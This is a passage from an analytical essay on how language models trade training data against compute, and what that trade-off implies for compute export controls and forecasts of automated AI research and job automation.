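Knoche's main reply is that the comparison leaves out what people inherit. The genome holds 0.75 gigabytes, or about 6 billion bits. The 200 million tokens of language that a person hears and reads by adulthood contain about 0.8 billion bits, at Knoche's estimate of four bits per token. Only part of the genome concerns the brain, but the inherited information could still be comparable to everything a person learns from words. One commenter cited a system that learned Atari-style games almost as efficiently as people after researchers built in general human assumptions about objects, physics, agents and goals. Another objected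 that the system did not use deep learning, so it may be weak evidence of how much data deep learning systems need.

The computation that went into evolution matters more for how hard a brain-like method is to find than for whether one is possible. Nobody adds the compute that went into discovering the transformer to the training compute of every model that uses it. If engineers could write down the brain's inherited structure, they could reuse it in the same way. Knoche thinks engineers could rediscover simple parts, such as curiosity, but would have to relearn much of the rest, which would take some compute.

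The brain is therefore reasonable evidence that some skills can be learned from much less data than current methods use. It is weaker evidence that the brain's method also needs less compute, because that depends on which estimate of the brain's computation is right. It also provides little evidence about the frontier for predicting text, since people are worse at predicting text than language models are.

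### What would show that the frontier is far away

A clear sign that the trade-off is not a matter of principle would be a method that matched a well-tuned baseline's loss with a tenth of the text and no more total compute. The Slowrun record saves slightly more text than that, but takes roughly 230 times the compute. A fair test of such a method would count the compute used to produce any synthetic text and exclude rewriting models trained on outside data. The result would also have to hold for large models and strong baselines, because several promising savings shrank with scale or disappeared when the baseline was improved.

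A saving that kept growing with scale would be even stronger evidence, because it would mean that loss falls faster with each added token, and so that the exponents measured so far describe today's methods more than language itself. The equivalent for practical skills would be to train the general algorithm that Byrnes described, which could learn to drive from 30 hours of lessons, with less compute than leading models use.

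Failing to find such a method is much weaker evidence that the frontier is near. Someone who knew only exhaustive search and elimination would have wrongly concluded that finding three bits in a hundred requires either many examples or many steps, when list matching can find them without many of either.

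## What the trade-off implies for AI forecasts

A far better learning algorithm may exist, but for now developers have to choose among known methods, and the best choice depends on the prices of text and compute. Forecasts of AI progress also depend on these prices, because a method that saves data has different consequences if only a few companies can afford the compute it needs.

### How prices determine the choice

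Suppose a compute-optimal training run costs D dollars for text and C dollars for compute. A recipe that uses 1/k of the text and m times the compute costs D/k + mC, which is less than the original if

D × (1 − 1/k) > C × (m − 1).

By the earlier estimates, using a larger model can halve the text needed for training but takes 1.26 times the compute. This saves money if the original text costs more than about half as much as the original compute. Using a quarter of the text takes 4.3 times the compute, so it saves money only if the original text costs more than about 4.4 times as much as the original compute.

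Even then, a quarter may not be the best choice, because the developer could stop at a half or a third. The last column shows how expensive text must be for each row to be a better choice than the one above it.

| Text used | Compute | Beats using all the text if D/C is above | Beats the row above if D/C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 1.07× | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Half | 1.26× | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| A third | 2.1× | 1.7 | 5 |
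| A quarter | 4.3× | 4.4 | 26 |

A developer whose text costs ten times as much as its compute should therefore use a third as much text. Repetition is more worthwhile for small models. At 600 million parameters, halving the text by repeating it takes about 5% more compute, so it saves money if the text costs more than a tenth as much as the compute.

These thresholds leave out the compute needed to run the finished model. The model that needs half the text is 2.5 times as large, so each answer takes 2.5 times the compute. If the developer expects to spend as much on running the original model as on training it, halving the text this way pays only when text costs more than 3.5 times as much as training compute. Repetition and distilled ensembles avoid this expense because the finished model stays small.

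### Web text and expert work

A commenter on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3 × 10²³ operations cost roughly $200,000. At that rate, training a 100-billion-parameter model on an 80,000-word book (about 100,000 tokens) costs 4 cents. Using a larger model to halve the amount of text would save money if the developer paid more than about 2 cents per book. If the developer trained ten such models on the same books, the threshold would be about 20 cents.

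Text collected from the open web may well cost less than that, which helps explain why developers have used so much of it. Licensed books almost certainly cost more. Once a developer has used all the suitable text, it cannot buy another trillion tokens at any ordinary price and can only choose how to use compute on the text it already has.

Expert demonstrations and practice tasks are expensive from the start. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes job listings for people who convert old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers who write realistic securities filings, and says the industry that supplies this material earns billions of dollars a year. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) writes that an engineer at one supplier, Mechanize, spends a week building each practice environment for reinforcement learning, to fix a single failure seen in a leading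 model.

The compute for practising costs much less than that week of an engineer's time. If a model with 100 billion active parameters makes 1,000 attempts of 50,000 tokens each, generating and training on them takes about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, or $27 at the commenter's rate. Even if idle chip capacity made this ten times as expensive, it would cost about $270, while the engineer's week costs thousands. So it makes sense to use hundreds or thousands of attempts per task, as Patel says developers do, even though the model learns much less from the later attempts than from the first ones.

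Total budgets do not show this price difference. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports that OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. This spending alone is comparable to the revenue of the whole expert-data industry, but it also covers experiments and other training that use no expert tasks.

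### What developers report about data

*GPT-4.5*, a page of notes on the model, quotes an April 2025 podcast in which members of the OpenAI team that trained GPT-4.5 discussed the project. One of them said that compute had largely limited OpenAI's research up to GPT-4, but that with GPT-4.5 the research had become "much more data bound" in some respects. Another expected a period of "stacking data efficiency wins: 10% here, 20% there".

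If each gain of that size made text 15% more useful and the gains multiplied fully, sixteen of them would cut the text needed about tenfold, and about eighty would close a 75,000-fold gap with people. Past improvements have overlapped, though, so more would be needed in practice. It is also unclear from the remark whether the gains would take extra compute, which a team short of data might accept.

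Large models are also expensive to run. OpenAI charged 15 times as much for GPT-4.5's input tokens as for GPT-4o's, and 10 times as much for its output tokens. GPT-5, the successor to GPT-4.5, took less compute to train. Epoch AI attributes this partly to OpenAI's greater focus on post-training (the reinforcement learning and other training that follow pretraining), where extra compute improved performance more.

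Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi K2, described similar priorities in the model's 2025 technical report. It wrote that the limited supply of high-quality text had made learning more from each token critical to further scaling. Moonshot trained the model with a version of Muon, which can save both text and compute. It also used compute to rewrite some of the training text so that the model could learn more from it.

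These statements support the view that good data has become a constraint, but they don't show how much compute can replace a given amount of data in the largest models. Companies rarely publish the experiments that would measure this.

### Knoche's forecast and controls on compute

Governments can try to control AI by restricting chip sales or monitoring large training runs. These controls work only if training a dangerous system takes more compute than most people can obtain. Knoche argues that they will stay relevant because the remaining gap in sample efficiency between models and humans will close through synthetic data, replay, planning inside learned models and larger networks, all of which use more compute per real example. Knoche concludes that training a system with human-like learning would take at least a thousand times as much compute as the best consumer graphics card can supply.

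A rise in compute per real example is not enough to support this conclusion, because total compute can fall at the same time. The threshold of a thousand cards is also fairly low. A card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second would perform about 3 × 10²¹ in a year. At the commenter's rate, a thousand times that amount would cost about $2 million, which many companies could afford. Controls on training compute would limit development to a handful of companies only if the requirement were far above Knoche's minimum.

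The barrier would also have to last. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability will fall about 20-fold in the next year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. A thousandfold barrier would disappear in a little over two years at 20-fold a year, or in about ten years at 2-fold. So a fixed legal limit on training compute can go out of date even if using less data always requires more compute at any given moment, because better methods reduce the compute needed for any given amount of data.

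A better argument for compute controls is that many past algorithmic improvements worked best in large training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this pattern as moderate evidence that limiting algorithmic research would be ineffective without limits on compute. If a known method becomes more valuable as training runs grow, developers can keep gaining efficiency without inventing anything. Limiting compute would slow both the growth of training runs and these efficiency gains.

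DeepSeek-V3 is a useful test because export controls restricted its developer's access to advanced chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that its final training run took 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, while Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 30.8 million hours on more powerful H100s. By Knoche's figures, both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so DeepSeek used much less compute but about the same amount of text. The export controls did not prevent DeepSeek from building a strong model, but Epoch AI notes that its most important innovations work best at scale, so a developer with far fewer chips would have gained less from them.

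Knoche limits the argument to training. A model can be much smaller than the system that produced it, so a highly capable one might run on a consumer graphics card even if its training took a data centre. Controls on training compute would restrict who could make such a model, but they wouldn't stop anyone with a copy from using it. Knoche expects the copy couldn't improve itself much on the same card, because continued learning would require more planning, replay and updates. That protection would be weak if a new method made continued learning much less demanding.

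### Byrnes's forecast of training on one card

Byrnes expects controls on large data centres to be of little use. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that language models lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" found in the human cortex, and that someone will eventually discover it. Byrnes reasons that the brain's basic design must be fairly simple because it fits in the genome, and that the same design that helped people hunt also let them develop science and build rockets. Based on views about what the brain computes, Byrnes guesses that someone could train human-level AI from scratch on roughly one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute used for language models in 2022. Tens of thousands of groups could then train such systems, so knowing where the big data centres are would help governments only marginally.

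In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes expects a method very different from today's, one that would not depend on training data for its abilities and would also need very little compute. A trade-off among today's methods is therefore only weak evidence against this forecast. It would rule the forecast out only if it held for all possible learning methods, and nobody has shown that for practical skills.

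The compute estimate is more open to doubt. Chinchilla, a 2022 model, took 5.9 × 10²³ operations to train. A thousandth of that would take a card running at 10¹⁴ operations a second about 68 days. But that amount is only about a tenth of 6 × 10²¹ operations, the lowest estimate given earlier for the brain's computation over 18 years. Byrnes can therefore be right only if the brain computes less than that estimate, or if the new method learns with much less computation than a child uses.

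Memory is another point of dispute. One critic of Byrnes's post counts each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses as a parameter, which at one byte each comes to 100 terabytes. Byrnes's estimate of at most 12.5 gigabytes is 8,000 times smaller and would fit on an ordinary gaming card. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) describes software that can train or fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter language model on a card with 16 gigabytes of memory. But compute-optimal training of that model would take almost two years at 10¹⁴ operations a second.

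Other critics doubt that a much better method exists. One commenter points out that several alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba and xLSTM, match it without substantially beating it, and infers that most gains come from scale. Another replies that the alternatives may share a limit because they all belong to the same general approach. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs in profitable technologies are rare, but cites wheels on suitcases as a simple idea that people could have had much earlier.

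Byrnes could be right about compute controls even if training would not fit on a single gaming card, because the controls' usefulness depends on how many groups can afford the training. The commenter who supplied the price of compute regarded 3 × 10²³ operations as roughly a human lifetime's worth, and expected their cost to fall from $200,000 to about $30,000 within five years. A method that needed that much compute would take about 95 years on the card in the example, but thousands of organisations could rent enough chips to train with it.

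### Forethought's forecast of automated research

*Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026), by the research organisation Forethought, describes a different route to sample-efficient AI. First, AI systems become as productive as human AI researchers. They then improve AI software at an accelerating rate while the supply of chips grows slowly, a process called a software intelligence explosion. During this period they find a learning algorithm at least as sample-efficient as people, which companies then use to train AI to do jobs throughout the economy. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, they would produce about 300 years of data per job. Forethought guesses that AI could then automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

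The forecast depends on what counts as software progress. Forethought defines it as getting the same capabilities from less compute and less data, and concludes that the explosion does not need a growing supply of data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines it as reducing the compute needed to train a given capability, through better algorithms or better data. Under that definition, software can improve while the need for text stays the same or rises, as happened when developers adopted the Chinchilla correction. Past progress in compute efficiency therefore can't show that automated researchers would also make learning sample-efficient. Forethought acknowledges that it is unclear how much sample efficiency has improved in language model training.

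It lists four possible routes: better training algorithms, learning from material in the prompt, synthetic data, and new approaches found by large-scale automated search. Synthetic data takes compute to produce. Learning from the prompt needs little new data and no further training, but the model has to process the material again in each session or store the results, so part of the resource use moves from training to running the model. The other two routes might reduce the need for both data and compute, but nobody has found the algorithms yet.

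Forethought argues that data problems would slow an intelligence explosion, but that it would still accelerate. Models learn about transformers from millions of human-written tutorials and programs. New techniques would lack these, so AI systems would have to generate their own. Data would also become harder to improve once its quality exceeded that of human experts. But even if these problems made every stage take 50% longer, each stage could still be shorter than the last.

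That argument holds only if the delay stays roughly proportional. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 8 and 5 months. Adding 50% gives 18, 12 and 7.5 months, so progress still accelerates. But if each improvement needs much more compute per unit of data saved than the last, the delay might multiply those times by 1.5, 3 and 6, giving 18, 24 and 30 months, and progress would slow. The known methods look more like the second case, since each further reduction in training text takes more compute than the last. A new algorithm might avoid that pattern, but Forethought does not show that it would.

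Forethought recognises a related problem, which it classes as a compute bottleneck. If algorithms work best with more compute, holding compute constant might halve the rate of progress and "very plausibly block" the explosion. Separating compute bottlenecks from data bottlenecks is less helpful if saving data takes more compute, because a data shortage then increases demand for compute just when chips are scarce. Synthetic data and heavier training would compete for those chips with the experiments needed to find better algorithms.

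Reed raised a different objection four months before Forethought's article. Reed argues that sample efficiency cannot help with many tasks because the relevant data doesn't exist. The internet has a lot of computer code, which is what programmers produce, but far fewer records of how people negotiate a deal or choose between drone designs. Written advice may not be enough either. Reed reports that Claude is not great at the board game *Dominion*, despite plenty of strategy advice online.

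The scaling laws for repeated and rewritten text are consistent with Reed's view on this point. Under these laws, derived text can add at most some multiple of the real text, so it adds nothing where there is no real text. Simulated practice can avoid that limit if the simulator gives reliable feedback, but Reed doubts that a simulator can give such feedback for tasks that depend on what customers or voters will do.

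Forethought replies that a learning algorithm can transfer even when a trained model does not. AlphaZero could learn both chess and Go, for example, and the transformer was developed for text but also works for images and sound. Automated researchers could develop an algorithm on some digital tasks and test it on very different ones before collecting real-world data. Reed and Forethought both expect AI to need real-world data for most jobs. They disagree about whether the algorithm can be developed before that data is collected, and about how long collection would then take.

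### When sample efficiency would not change the timing

In an older forum exchange about undiscovered algorithms, one commenter argued that even a very sample-efficient method might need so much compute to produce an autonomous researcher that ordinary, inefficient training could produce a similar one with the same amount. In that case, the new method would not affect timelines. The commenter also thought that a lack of data would not soon limit scaling, because repeated text could support training runs costing up to about $100 billion.

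Not every cut in data should be treated as faster progress, because the method that achieves it may use compute inefficiently. A developer with plenty of unused text can choose ordinary training instead, but for one that has run out of suitable text, a compute-heavy method may be the only way to make further progress. The $100 billion estimate also depends on how well repeating data works in very large models, which remains uncertain. Another participant agreed that using less data need not reduce compute, but thought it probably would.

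### Patel's forecast of automation without efficient learning

Patel argues that companies can automate a lot of office work before AI learns as efficiently as people do. Many tasks are common enough to justify huge amounts of expert data and practice, because a model can use the same training in billions of sessions. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would be too expensive to train, and could then work on only one project at a time.

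If a developer spent $1 billion on training a model for common office tasks and the model was used in 10 billion sessions, training would cost 10 cents per session. Raising the training bill by half to save scarce data would add 5 cents. But if the developer spent $1 million on training for one firm's unusual procedure and the firm used the model only 10,000 times, training would cost $100 per session. If saving data required a lot of extra compute, the expense would therefore slow the automation of rare tasks much more than that of common ones.

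Knoche similarly argues that even if AI remained 100 times less data-efficient than people, it could quickly replace workers wherever running another copy cost less than their wages. People would keep an advantage in work that changes faster than developers can collect data and retrain models. Reed's objection applies here too, because even a common task can leave few usable records of how people do it.

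Patel accepts that some jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems far from anything in the training data. Patel would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was in mid-2026. For such jobs, AI companies hope to automate research first and have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. Patel leaves open whether systems that still learn inefficiently can do that research.
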